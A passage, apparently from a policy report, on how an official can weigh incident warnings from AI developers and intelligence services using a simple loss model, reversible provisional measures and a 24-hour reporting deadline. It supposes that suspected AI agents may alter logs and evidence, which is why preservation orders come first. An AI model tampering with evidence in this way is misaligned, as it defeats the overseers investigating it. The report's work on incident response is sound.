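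Firms can usually give this information, but intelligence services often won't, because naming a source may destroy it. A service might agree to state only whether it observed the incident on its own networks or learned of it from someone else. That answer might have exposed some of the repetition in the Niger uranium reports. But the official can't verify it, and a service that wants its warning to count has a reason to claim first-hand knowledge. Secrecy also complicates the channel between Washington and Beijing. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

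### Acting before the comparison is complete

An official who does nothing while the reports come in is giving a response of 0. If the severity is 0.6, a response of 0 leads to a loss of 0.36, while a response of 0.5 leads to a loss of only 0.01. Waiting several days for an exact answer may therefore cause far more loss than comparing the reports could prevent.

The models suggest that the official can start with a response of about 0.5, whether the first report is a mild one from the developer or a grave one from the service. If the developer were the only source, its bias of 0.2 would let it distinguish only the most severe tenth of incidents from the rest, so a mild report would justify a response of 0.45. A grave report from the service alone would justify 0.55.

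Setting this provisional response in advance also keeps the remaining reports independent. If any credible warning brings the same measures, the other parties can't infer from them what the first report contained. If the official instead adjusted the measures after each report, the last party to file could guess what the others had reported.

Acting on a single warning will often disrupt harmless activity, because about seven in ten such warnings would be false at the detection rates used earlier. The government's provisional measures should therefore be easy to undo, such as isolating the suspected agents and warning likely targets. An order to preserve logs should come first, because it imposes little burden, however severe the suspected incident, and agents may be able to alter the evidence. A firm that loses several days of work to false alarms may become slower to report, so the measures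 should lapse unless the official renews them.

A time limit would keep the official from waiting for a party that gains from delay. The World Health Organization gives countries 24 hours to reply to an outside report, and the same period would be reasonable for a first severity figure. The official would then compare whatever had arrived, but wait to take measures that are hard to reverse, such as a long shutdown or retaliation against another country, until the fuller reports arrived.

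Some incidents won't allow 24 hours for collecting and comparing warnings. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command and control, communication should quickly reach both countries' leaders. The leaders would have to decide with few reports and little time to ask where each came from.
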